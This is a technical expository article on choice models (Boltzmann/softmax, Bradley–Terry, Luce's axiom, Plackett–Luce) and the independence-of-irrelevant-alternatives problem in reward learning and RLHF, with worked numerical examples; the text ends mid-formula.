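# Rankings over many options and the independence-of-irrelevant-alternatives problem

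## Choosing from a set and learning rewards from choices

A choice model assigns a probability to each option a person might pick from a set. Economists use choice models to forecast how people will travel or what they will buy, and psychologists use them to describe judgement. Machine learning researchers also use them to infer people's preferences from the choices they made. The usual model treats every option as distinct, and a small example from robotics shows how this can go wrong when some options are nearly the same.

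Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally good. The standard model, the Boltzmann choice rule, gives each path a probability of 50 percent. If there are two more paths on the right, just as good as the first one there and very similar to it, the rule gives each of the four paths 25 percent. The predicted chance of going left falls by half, although the left path is as good as before. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) open *LESS is More* with this case and doubt that adding a few similar paths on the right should change the prediction so much.

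The error affects more than forecasts, because engineers also use these probabilities to infer preferences from behaviour. If people still go left half the time when there are four paths, the Boltzmann rule can fit this only if the left path has a higher reward than the others. A robot that acts on this reward will then favour the left path, even though no one preferred it.

### Options, choice sets and rewards

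An option, or alternative, is anything a person can choose or rank, such as a product or a written response. The options available at one choice make up the choice set. In robotics, an option is often a trajectory, which is a whole sequence of states or actions, such as a robot arm's path from a shelf to a table. A reward, which economists call utility, is a number that expresses how good an option is to the person.

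There are too many trajectories to learn a separate reward for each, so researchers describe a trajectory by a feature vector, a list of measured properties, and assume that the reward depends only on these properties. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a small grid world with a rug in the middle. Their features are whether the robot goes over the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty and whether it reaches the goal. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, learning it means learning three weights, which also determine the reward for paths that nobody has demonstrated.

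A choice set can be explicit or implicit. Someone who compares two trajectories on a screen chooses from an explicit set of two. Jeon and colleagues interpret demonstrating a movement to a robot as a choice from an implicit set of every movement the person could have shown. They even treat switching a robot off as a choice, with letting it carry on as the other option. This interpretation lets one formula describe very different kinds of behaviour. However, they acknowledge that because nobody observes an implicit set, the engineer may assume the wrong one and infer a worse reward.

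### The Boltzmann choice rule

Under the Boltzmann choice rule, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option x in a choice set S,

P(x | S) = exp(r(x)/T) / Σ exp(r(y)/T),

where the sum runs over every option y in S, r is the reward and T is a positive number called the temperature. Many papers write β for 1/T and call it the rationality coefficient or the inverse temperature. The rule also goes by the names softmax and logit.

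Suppose options A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

| Option | Reward | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

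As the temperature falls towards zero, the person almost always takes the best option. As it rises, the choice approaches pure chance.

Choices alone don't determine the zero point or the units of the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so only differences between rewards matter. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature also leaves them unchanged. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data identify only the product of the feature weights and the scale (his name for the inverse temperature), so modellers commonly set the scale to 1. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore produce the same data as a careless person with strong ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that to tell them apart, a researcher needs some choices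 for which the true reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* that overestimating β, which means taking people to be more precise than they are, is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

Jeon and colleagues give a derivation that justifies using the exponential rather than some other increasing function. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain margin of the best available reward. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a higher temperature. Another reason for using the exponential is convenience, since the formula is short and has a simple gradient.

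With only two options the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model. At a temperature of 1,

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person choosing between A and B from the table takes A with probability 73.1 percent, and between A and C with probability 88.1 percent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo, who spoke of "playing strengths" in 1929; Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. It fits the probabilities for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n options with only n − 1 free parameters, but it cannot represent cycles such as rock–paper–scissors, where each option tends to beat one of the others and lose to the other.

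The odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1 both in the two-way choice and in the table, where C is also available. This illustrates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present.

### Random utility and Gumbel noise

Taken literally, the Boltzmann rule describes a person who chooses by rolling a weighted die. Random utility models give a more natural account, in which each option's value to a person is its reward plus a random noise term, and the person picks the option with the highest value. The choice looks random only to an observer who cannot see the noise.

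McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits the idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 while searching for laws of perception. McFadden also points out that the mathematics permits two readings. A single person's evaluations may vary from one occasion to the next, or each person may have fixed tastes that differ from other people's, so that the randomness comes from which person the experimenter happens to ask. Data on language models probably contain both kinds of noise. In one project that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, the people who judged the model's responses agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, even after the researchers had screened them.

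The choice rule depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, which gives the probit model. This model is easy to handle for two options but has no convenient closed formula for more, and McFadden judged the computation impractical beyond a handful of options with the methods of his day. The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, is easier to work with. A standard Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). If the noise on each option is an independent draw from this distribution, multiplied by the temperature T, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann rule. McFadden, who calls the distribution "Weibull", adds that it is the only distribution of independent and identically distributed noise that yields this rule.

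The independence condition is easy to overlook. It means that a person who happens to like one path is no more likely than usual to like the path right beside it, which is hard to believe.

### Learning rewards by maximum likelihood

Reward learning infers rewards from behaviour, most often by maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose people compare A with B a hundred times and prefer A in 73 cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal rewards give each outcome a probability of one half, so the log-probability of the whole record is −69.3. It is −58.3 if A's reward is higher by 1, and −66.7 if it is higher by 2. The log-probability is highest when the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, about 0.99, where the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time, matching the data.

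With many options and features the principle is the same, but a computer has to search for the peak. McFadden notes that for the logit model with a weighted sum of features the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has at most one peak and a search that climbs steadily will not get stuck on a lower one. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. A peak also doesn't always exist. If people prefer A in all hundred cases, a larger reward gap always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit unless the researcher penalises large rewards. A Bayesian version starts from a prior belief over possible rewards and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice, which gives a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate.

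One main use of the method is learning from demonstrations, also called inverse reinforcement learning. A person guides a robot arm or steers a vehicle, and the learner treats the resulting trajectory as a Boltzmann choice from all possible trajectories. The numerator of the formula is easy to compute, but the denominator is a sum, or for continuous movements an integral, over everything the person might have done. For a robot arm, nobody can calculate it exactly. Engineers approximate it, often with a finite sample of trajectories, so the result depends on which trajectories are in the sample. Kaufmann and colleagues list other weaknesses: demonstrations generally do not determine the reward robustly, they require someone who can perform the task well, and people often demonstrate behaviour that differs from what they would want from the machine.

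The other main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to adjust language models after their initial training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure. For a given prompt the model generates candidate responses, and a person marks which of two she prefers. Developers then train a reward model, usually itself a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. For each comparison the training loss is

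log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice, so minimising it over all comparisons is maximum likelihood estimation. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty keeps its distribution of responses close to that of the original model.

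That last step can enlarge small errors. In the idealised solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(s · r), where r is its learned reward and s grows as the developers weaken the penalty. If the learned reward for one response is one unit too high, the odds of that response against any other are about 2.7 times too high at s = 1 and about 148 times too high at s = 5.

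### Pairwise comparisons, best-of-k choices and full rankings

People can express a preference among several options in more or less detail. A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person prefers. A best-of-k choice records the favourite out of k and leaves the rest unordered. A full ranking puts all k in order from best to worst.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used best-of-k choices in early work on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four responses to a prompt, asked for the best one, and fitted the reward with the Boltzmann rule over all four. They used four because a person has to read the prompt in any case, and comparing more responses spreads the time spent reading it over more of them. A demonstration has the same form, but k is so large that nobody can list the options.

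Ranking a set of responses gives more information than choosing a favourite, though the person reads the same responses either way. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, and a full ranking settles all six pairwise comparisons between them, while a favourite settles only the three that involve it. Statisticians usually assign a probability to a whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as repeated Boltzmann choices of the best option among those left. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers of language models often take the simpler course of converting the ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies. The probability of a pairwise choice has only two terms in its denominator, whereas that of a best-of-k choice, like the first step of a Plackett–Luce ranking, has all k, including those for any near-duplicates, which are options that the chooser regards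 as almost the same as another in the set.

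## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

When C joined A and B in the earlier example, the odds of A against B stayed at 2.72 to 1. IIA requires this of every pair of options. For any options x and y, and any two choice sets S and S′ that contain both,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | S′) / P(y | S′).

The probabilities usually change from one set to another, but their ratio has to stay the same. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959 as his Choice Axiom. In his equivalent formulation, the probabilities for a smaller set are those for the full set, rescaled to add up to one. If C drops out of the example, the probabilities of A and B grow in proportion, A's from 66.5 to 73.1 percent and B's from 24.5 to 26.9 percent.

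### Luce's theorem

Luce proved that, if every probability is positive, IIA holds exactly when each option x has a fixed positive weight w(x) and people choose in proportion to the weights:

P(x | S) = w(x) / Σ w(y), summing over every y in S.

One direction is immediate. If people choose this way, the sums cancel from the ratio, leaving w(x)/w(y) in every set.

For the other direction, let U be the set of all options and take w(x) = P(x | U) as the weight of x. Applying IIA to S and U gives P(y | S) = P(x | S) · w(y)/w(x) for every y in S. Summing over all y in S gives 1 = P(x | S) · Σ w(y)/w(x), so P(x | S) = w(x)/Σ w(y), which is the formula.

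The weights are unique up to a common factor. If we define r(x) as the logarithm of w(x), the formula becomes the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 1, so IIA and positive probabilities together imply the Boltzmann rule. The probabilities must be positive because the ratio is undefined when y has probability zero.

### From pairs to larger sets

IIA lets a researcher learn rewards from small choice sets and predict choices from large ones. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 75 percent of the time and C to D two thirds of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. If D has weight 1, C must have weight 2, B weight 6 and A weight 9. The weights add up to 18, so when people choose from all four options, the predicted probabilities are 9/18 for A, 6/18 for B, 2/18 for C and 1/18 for D.

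| Option | Weight | Reward (log of weight) | Predicted share of choices from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2.20 | 50.0% |
| B | 6 | 1.79 | 33.3% |
| C | 2 | 0.69 | 11.1% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5.6% |

Four options form eleven choice sets of two or more, and these three comparisons determine the probabilities in all of them. With ten options, nine comparisons would determine the probabilities in all 1,013 sets.

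The remaining pairs can be used to check IIA, which requires the odds of A against C to equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Here that gives 4.5 to 1, so people should prefer A to C about 82 percent of the time. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, when the data cover all pairs, choices fit fixed weights if and only if this product rule holds, while Luce's theorem requires data from every possible choice set. Most experiments and surveys cover neither all pairs nor all choice sets.

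Pairwise data can pass this check even though IIA fails in larger sets. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) imagine three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people love dogs and half love cats, and people pick at random between guesses they like equally. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the three guesses appear to have equal rewards, and the Boltzmann rule predicts that each will get a third of the choices when all three are offered. But "dog" would get half, and "cat" and "feline" a quarter each.

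*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for the probit model with correlated noise, which does not assume IIA. For three or more options, infinitely many versions of the model agree on every pairwise probability. In the simplest case, all average rewards are equal, and every pair splits 50–50 however strongly the noise on different options is correlated. Best-of-three choices do determine the model, up to shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice. Pairwise data are therefore sufficient only if the researcher already assumes IIA or something similar.

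### When the noise has to be Gumbel

McFadden's claim that only Gumbel noise yields the Boltzmann rule depends on several conditions. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) considers random utility models whose noise terms are drawn independently from one distribution.

A short calculation shows why Gumbel noise gives Luce's formula. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable Y, the kind that describes waiting times. If the reward of an option is log w, its value is log w − log Y = log(w/Y), so the option with the highest value is the one with the smallest Y/w. We can think of Y/w as the time until an alarm clock rings, where a clock with weight w rings at a rate of w per minute. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

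Whether other noise works depends on the size of the choice sets. For pairs, Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that noise works exactly when the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise meets this condition, and so does its mirror image, whose long tail points down. Yellott cites a third example, whose formula fills at least a page. For experiments that cover both pairs and triples, he proves that only Gumbel noise works.

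McFadden (1974) and Yellott (1971, unpublished) had independently proved weaker versions of the 1977 theorem. Both versions required agreement with Luce's rule in choice sets of every size and put a technical restriction on the noise. McFadden's restriction holds, for instance, if the noise's characteristic function (its Fourier transform) is never zero. The 1977 theorem drops this restriction and requires agreement only in sets of up to three options. It still requires the difference between two noise terms to have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution over the entire real line, and the model to reproduce Luce's rule for every possible assignment of rewards.

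Choices that satisfy IIA are evidence of Gumbel noise only if the noise is known to be independent across options. Suppose a person's choices satisfy IIA, and her mood then adds the same random amount to the value of every option. The mood cancels whenever she compares two options, so her choices still satisfy IIA, but the total noise on each option can now have a quite different distribution.

### Copying every option and copying only one

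Yellott also offers a reason why noise might be Gumbel. Suppose a person can have a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. If each drink is replaced with k identical copies and she still takes only one drink in total, it seems reasonable that her chance of taking coffee should not depend on k. Luce's rule has this property because every weight is multiplied by k and the factor cancels.

Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise has it. The person takes coffee if the best of the k coffees beats the best of the k teas and the best of the k milks. If F(x) is the probability that one noise term falls below x, the probability that all k fall below x is F(x) to the power k. For the choice probabilities to survive the copying, this must be the same curve as F, merely shifted along the axis. Gumbel noise satisfies the condition with a shift of log k:

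exp(−exp(−x))^k = exp(−exp(−(x − log k))).

Yellott proves that no other distribution does. Normal noise fails because the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, which favours the better option. If coffee is ahead of tea by one standard deviation of the noise, a person takes coffee 76 percent of the time when offered one of each, but about 89 percent of the time when offered ten of each.

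But when only one option is copied, its k copies together get a bonus of log k in reward, and the other options get no matching bonus to cancel it. Under the Boltzmann rule with equal rewards, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" cuts the chance of "dog" from a half to a third. Xu and colleagues say this "makes no sense", since "cat" and "feline" are synonyms. In the same way, the three similar paths on the right of the obstacle together get a bonus of log 3, or about 1.10.

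Both results depend on giving each copy its own independent noise. If identical cups shared their noise, copying one drink or all of them would change nothing, whatever the noise distribution. Yellott's argument is therefore good support for the Gumbel distribution if we assume independence, but it doesn't justify that assumption. Without independence, his condition is also weaker than IIA. The pet lovers violate IIA but satisfy his condition, since doubling all three messages leaves "dog" with half the choices.

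### Arrow's condition, regularity and independence of clones

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on rules that combine many voters' rankings into one group ranking. The condition requires the group's order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders x and y. It compares different sets of voters' rankings, whereas Luce's condition compares different choice sets while people's preferences stay fixed.

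A rule can satisfy Luce's condition and break Arrow's. Suppose five people rank A, B and C, and a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. From any set on offer, the group picks each option with probability proportional to its total points. Luce's condition holds because these totals don't depend on which options are on offer. If three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A has 11 points and B has 12. If the last two switch to B, A, C, A rises to 13 and overtakes B. This breaks Arrow's condition, because nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

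The reverse happens if the group draws one voter at random and adopts that person's ranking. In each draw, the group's order of x and y depends only on how the chosen voter orders them, as Arrow requires. Suppose half the voters put "dog" first, a quarter put "cat" first and "dog" last, and a quarter put "feline" first and "dog" last. The odds of "dog" against "cat" are 1 to 1 when only these two are available and 2 to 1 when "feline" is added, so Luce's condition fails.

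Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Luce's rule always satisfies regularity because a new option only enlarges the denominator. *Odds supermodularity and the Luce rule* (2021) derives Luce's rule from positive probabilities and a strengthened form of regularity. Regularity alone is much weaker than IIA, and the pet lovers' choices satisfy it while violating IIA. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, provided that adding options doesn't change the values of the old ones, because an option that beats everything in a large set also beats everything in a smaller one.

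When all choice probabilities are positive, IIA rules out cases where adding an option makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Such cases become possible if people first make a shortlist and then apply Luce's rule to it, with IIA required only between options that both have a chance of being chosen. Suppose A and B have weight 2 and C has weight 1. A person offered A and B shortlists both and chooses A half the time. Offered all three, she shortlists only A and C, and chooses A two thirds of the time. Adding C has made A more likely, which violates regularity. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) identifies which shortlisting habits guarantee regularity for any weights. One requirement is that a larger menu produce a longer shortlist than any smaller menu it contains, whenever the two shortlists overlap. The person in the example doesn't meet this requirement,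 because her shortlists overlap but both have two options.

Independence of clones is a criterion for voting rules that the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Adding a clone of one candidate should not change the chances of the candidates outside the group of clones. Ordinary plurality voting fails: if 60 percent of voters prefer A to B, A wins, but a clone of A can split that vote 30–30 and hand B the victory with 40 percent. (Robustness to approximate clones, which concerns learned rewards, adapts this idea.)

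Luce's IIA condition conflicts with independence of clones. Suppose "cat" and "feline" are clones, and "dog" has a probability of one half in a two-way choice against either. When all three are available, independence of clones requires "dog" to keep its probability of one half, but IIA requires all three to be equally likely, which reduces "dog" to one third. The Boltzmann rule satisfies IIA but violates independence of clones, while drawing a voter at random satisfies independence of clones but violates IIA.

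### When a group violates what each member satisfies

Even if every individual follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, the group as a whole usually doesn't. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) models the users of a language model as a mixture of types, each with its own reward function, and averages the types' choice probabilities. Suppose half the people give "dog" weight 9 and each of the two cat words weight 1, while the other half give "dog" weight 1 and each cat word weight 9.

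| Who chooses | "dog" from {dog, cat} | "dog" from all three | "cat" from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers | 90% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Cat lovers | 10% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 43.5% | 28.2% |

The odds of choosing "dog" over "cat" are 9 to 1 among dog lovers and 1 to 9 among cat lovers, whether or not "feline" is an option. For the whole population, adding "feline" raises the odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Most of those who choose "feline" are cat lovers, so dog lovers make up a larger share of those who still choose "dog" or "cat". Regularity still holds for the population, because adding "feline" doesn't increase the share of any existing option in either group.

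Xu and colleagues include such averages, which they call soft choice models, among the models that satisfy IIA. This is true if there is only one type, but the table shows that it is false in general. This matters for RLHF because developers pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues object that IIA amounts to assuming one utility function for all users. In the example, a person who has picked "cat" over "dog" is a cat lover with probability 90 percent, so she will pick "feline" over "dog" with probability 82 percent. Under a single reward with fresh noise at each choice, that probability would be 50 percent, whatever she had picked before.

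## How the Plackett–Luce model breaks a ranking into choices

Luce's rule gives the probability of a single choice, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best option from the full set for first place, then the best of those left for second, and continues until one option remains. Every pick follows Luce's rule with the same weights, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the picks' probabilities.

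Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. The person puts A first with probability 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7. With A removed, she puts B second with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, which leaves C last. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.381. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

| Order | Picks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
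| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

For a ranking of k options with x₁ first and xₖ last, the formula is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = Π w(xᵢ) / (w(xᵢ) + w(xᵢ₊₁) + … + w(xₖ)),

where the product runs from i = 1 to k. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), the formula follows from Luce's axiom of 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett also derived it in 1975. Economists often call it the rank-ordered or exploded logit.

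### One race, one draw of noise

We can explain the formula for rankings with the same alarm clocks we used for Luce's formula, each with a rate equal to its option's weight. This time we let all the clocks ring, and the order in which they ring is the ranking.

The probability that B and C both ring after time t, with B before C, is the integral of 2e^(−2s) · e^(−s) from s = t to infinity, which is (2/3)e^(−3t). Multiplying this by the density of A's ringing time, 4e^(−4t), and integrating over all t ≥ 0 gives 4/7 × 2/3 again. The probability factors this way because exponential waiting times are memoryless, which means that the remaining wait for a clock that hasn't rung has the same distribution as at the start. When A rings first, it is therefore as if B and C were starting again at the same rates.

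As with a single choice, the shortest waiting time corresponds to the highest sum of reward and Gumbel noise. So if a person adds one Gumbel draw to each reward and sorts the options by total, from highest to lowest, her rankings have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

Someone who sorts draws noise only once, whereas someone who chooses stage by stage may draw fresh noise before every pick, and could value B differently in the second round than in the first. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, prove that both procedures give each ranking the same probability. This isn't obvious, because if A comes first in the sort, B and C must both have fallen below A. The proof relies on a special property of independent Gumbel noise: the highest value in a group is independent of which member has it. Knowing that B and C fell below A therefore limits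 how high the better of them can be, but B is still the better one with probability 2/3.

Other noise generally lacks this property. Suppose A's value is always 0, B's is equally likely to be 10 or −1, and C's is equally likely to be 1 or −2, with B and C drawn independently. If A comes first in a sort, B must be at −1 and C at −2, so B always comes second. With a fresh draw for the second pick, B would beat C only three-quarters of the time. Ragain and Ugander (2018) note in *Choosing to Rank* that sorting and stage-by-stage choice give the same rankings under the Boltzmann rule but not under other random utility models. For the property to hold, the noise must also have the same scale for every option, a condition *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) includes when citing Yellott's theorem for rankings.

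The agreement also lets a program draw a random ranking by adding noise and sorting once, which is faster than making the choices one after another. *PLR* (2026) uses this in its method for ordering the worked examples in a language model's prompt.

### Stopping early and leaving options out

A best-of-k choice is a ranking that stops after the first pick, so its probability is the first factor of the product. For A this is 4/7, which is also the sum of the probabilities of the two orders in the table that begin with A. A top-m ranking lists the best m options in order and leaves the rest unordered, so its probability is the product of the first m factors. With the weights 9, 6, 2 and 1 from the earlier four-option example, a person lists A and then B as her top two with probability 9/18 × 6/9 = 1/3, regardless of how she would have ordered C and D.

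de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, apply both forms to batches of trajectories from language-model agents. A Plackett–Luce model describes a full ranking of the batch, and a single Boltzmann choice describes which trajectory wins. They assume IIA explicitly, so that the rankings of many small batches fit one overall order.

If we delete C from every ranking in the table, A ranks above B in three of the orders, with a total probability of 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.095 = 0.667. This is the 4/6 that Luce's rule gives for a choice between A and B alone. The probabilities match because ignoring C's clock doesn't change when the other two ring. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states that the ranking of any subset also follows a Plackett–Luce model with the same weights, a property called marginal consistency.

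A researcher who wants a ranking of five products can show people only those five, or take a ranking of fifty and delete the other forty-five. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, point out that the two procedures give the same distribution under the Plackett–Luce model, so nobody needs to know which one produced the data. They add that requiring the two procedures to agree is a weaker condition than Luce's axiom. For example, if each of the pet lovers from the previous section has a settled order for "dog", "cat" and "feline", deleting "feline" leaves the order of the other two intact, yet their choices violate IIA.

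### Two assumptions in one formula

The formula assumes that IIA holds at every stage and that each later pick uses the same weights as a direct choice from the remaining options, whatever the person has already picked. Luce introduced the step from choices to rankings separately and, as Ragain and Ugander report, called it the "ranking postulate".

The ranking postulate can fail while IIA holds. Suppose a person takes care over her first pick and then loses interest, so that her later picks have probabilities proportional to the square roots of the weights. These later picks are still Boltzmann choices, but at a higher temperature. When B and C are the only options, she picks B with probability 0.667, but after ranking A first, she ranks B second with probability 0.586. The order A, B, C then has probability 0.335 instead of 0.381.

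IIA can also fail while the postulate holds. Ragain and Ugander build rankings from repeated choices but replace Luce's rule with models in which an option's appeal depends on what else is in the set. They tested these models on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, scoring each model by the average negative log-probability of rankings not used to fit it, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random would score log(10!), or 15.10. The Plackett–Luce model scored 14.24, and the best context-dependent model scored 13.47, nearly doubling the improvement over guessing.

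In three Irish elections from 2002, the richer models predicted voters' first preferences about as well as Plackett–Luce did, but they predicted the next few preferences better. Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters rank only the candidates of one party. Plackett–Luce gives each candidate a fixed weight, so ranking one party member first doesn't improve a colleague's odds of coming second relative to any other remaining candidate.

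These results count against the model for a population, but not necessarily for individual voters. As with the dog and cat lovers, pooling people who each have their own fixed weights can produce the same pattern. Also, when everyone ranks the same full set, they reach a smaller set only by picking the other options first. A change in the odds could therefore come from the options that remain or from having already picked the others. To separate these explanations, a researcher would also have to offer the smaller set on its own.

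### Proportional hazards and divisive options

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, connects the Plackett–Luce formula to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. The formula is identical to the partial likelihood of Cox's proportional hazards model of 1972. In terms of the clocks, an option's hazard at time t is the rate at which its clock rings at that moment, given that it has been silent until then. Cox's model assumes

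hazard of x at time t = h₀(t) · w(x),

where h₀ is a baseline that all options share.

The clocks can therefore speed up or slow down over time, as long as they all do so by the same factor, because this changes when they ring but not the order. The ratio between their hazards must stay constant, so if A's hazard is twice B's at the start, it must be twice B's throughout. This means that if A is more likely than B to have rung by one moment, it is more likely to have rung by every other moment too.

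A divisive option breaks this condition. Suppose half the people put a dish X first and the other half put it last, while everyone orders Y and Z at random. X's clock is the most likely to ring early, because half the people put it first. Later its hazard is low, because only the people who put it last are still waiting for it to ring.

Every pair in this example splits 50–50, so fitting the model to pairwise data gives the options equal weights. The model then predicts that X comes first, second and last a third of the time each, but X never comes second. Giving X a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 matches X's share of first places, but the model still predicts that X comes second a third of the time and last only a sixth of the time. With one weight per option, the model can rank X higher or lower overall, but it cannot make X come first half the time and last the other half.

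Nagpal warns that such disagreement among the people who judge responses will probably distort the rewards in language models' training data. The paper contains no experiment, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The example also suggests that the warning has a limit, because the error appears only when someone uses the pairs to predict a choice or ranking among all three options, as with the three guesses about pets.

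### Ranking from the worst up

A person could also build a ranking from the bottom by picking the worst option, setting it aside and then picking the worst of the rest. The natural weights for being worst are the inverses, 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C, because they leave every two-way comparison unchanged. For example, A still beats B with probability 2/3.

The ranking probabilities nevertheless differ. To produce A, C, B, the person must first pick B as the worst, with probability 2/7, and then C as worse than A, with probability 4/5. The product is 0.229, compared with 0.190 in the best-first model. The probability of B, A, C falls from 0.229 in the best-first model to 0.190. The probabilities of A, B, C and C, B, A stay the same only because these weights halve at each step. Ragain and Ugander cite Luce's result that, for three or more options, the two models agree only when every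 ranking is equally likely.

In the best-first model, knowing which option came first doesn't change the probabilities for the order of the others, but knowing which came last does. For example, A ranks above B with probability 0.667 overall, but with probability 0.625 if C is last. This is because C is more likely to finish last when B comes first, since C then has to beat A, the stronger option, for second place. In the worst-first model, the order of the others depends on which option came first but not on which came last.

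The two models also correspond to different noise. Sorting options by reward plus Gumbel noise gives the best-first model, and subtracting the noise instead gives the worst-first one. Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so an option occasionally seems much better than usual when the noise is added and much worse when it is subtracted. Both kinds of noise produce the same pairwise probabilities, so isolated pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the models, however many there are.

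Complete rankings give only thin evidence about whether the model fits better from the best down or from the worst up. On the sushi data, Ragain and Ugander found that fixed weights fitted slightly better from the worst up, scoring 14.13 against 14.24 (lower is better), with standard errors of 0.02. On ten smaller collections of complete rankings, the gap was within the margin of error. Best-first did better in the elections, where most voters listed only their favourites, but that comparison is unfair because the worst-first version for partial lists models only the order among the listed candidates and gives every set of that size the same probability of being listed.

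The sushi data also show how easily reversed rankings can go unnoticed. The original description of the dataset had the order backwards, so some earlier researchers analysed the rankings upside down. Checking the model's fit would not have revealed the error, because the Plackett–Luce model fits these rankings slightly better in reverse.

Ragain and Ugander found the last few places slightly easier to predict than the first few, which would make sense if people agree more about what they dislike. But the rankings don't show whether people start with the sushi they like least, because a ranking doesn't record the order in which a person made it. Suppose someone picks C as the worst with probability 0.610, B with 0.286 and A with 0.105. She then ranks the remaining two, putting A above B with probability 0.625, A above C with 0.667, and B above C with 0.545. Her rankings have exactly the best-first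 probabilities in the table, even though she works from worst to best.

Each of her picks depends only on the options that remain, though the picks don't follow fixed weights. The same construction works for any number of options, because in the best-first model the order within the top group is independent of the order within the bottom group once we know which options are in each. Ragain and Ugander claim the opposite for four or more options, but their counterexample treats a joint probability as a conditional one. The fit of a model with fixed weights is therefore weak evidence about where in the ranking people start. To find out, a researcher would have to record the order in which people place the options.

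## Fitting a reward to rankings by whole order, top choice or pairs

A developer who has rankings of several responses can fit a reward to them in three ways: to the whole order, to the choice of the favourite alone, or to the pairwise comparisons that each ranking implies. Each way has its own loss, the number that training makes as small as possible. At a temperature of 1, for a ranking with x₁ first and xₖ last, the losses are

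- whole order: Σ [log(exp(r(xᵢ)) + … + exp(r(xₖ))) − r(xᵢ)], summing over i from 1 to k − 1
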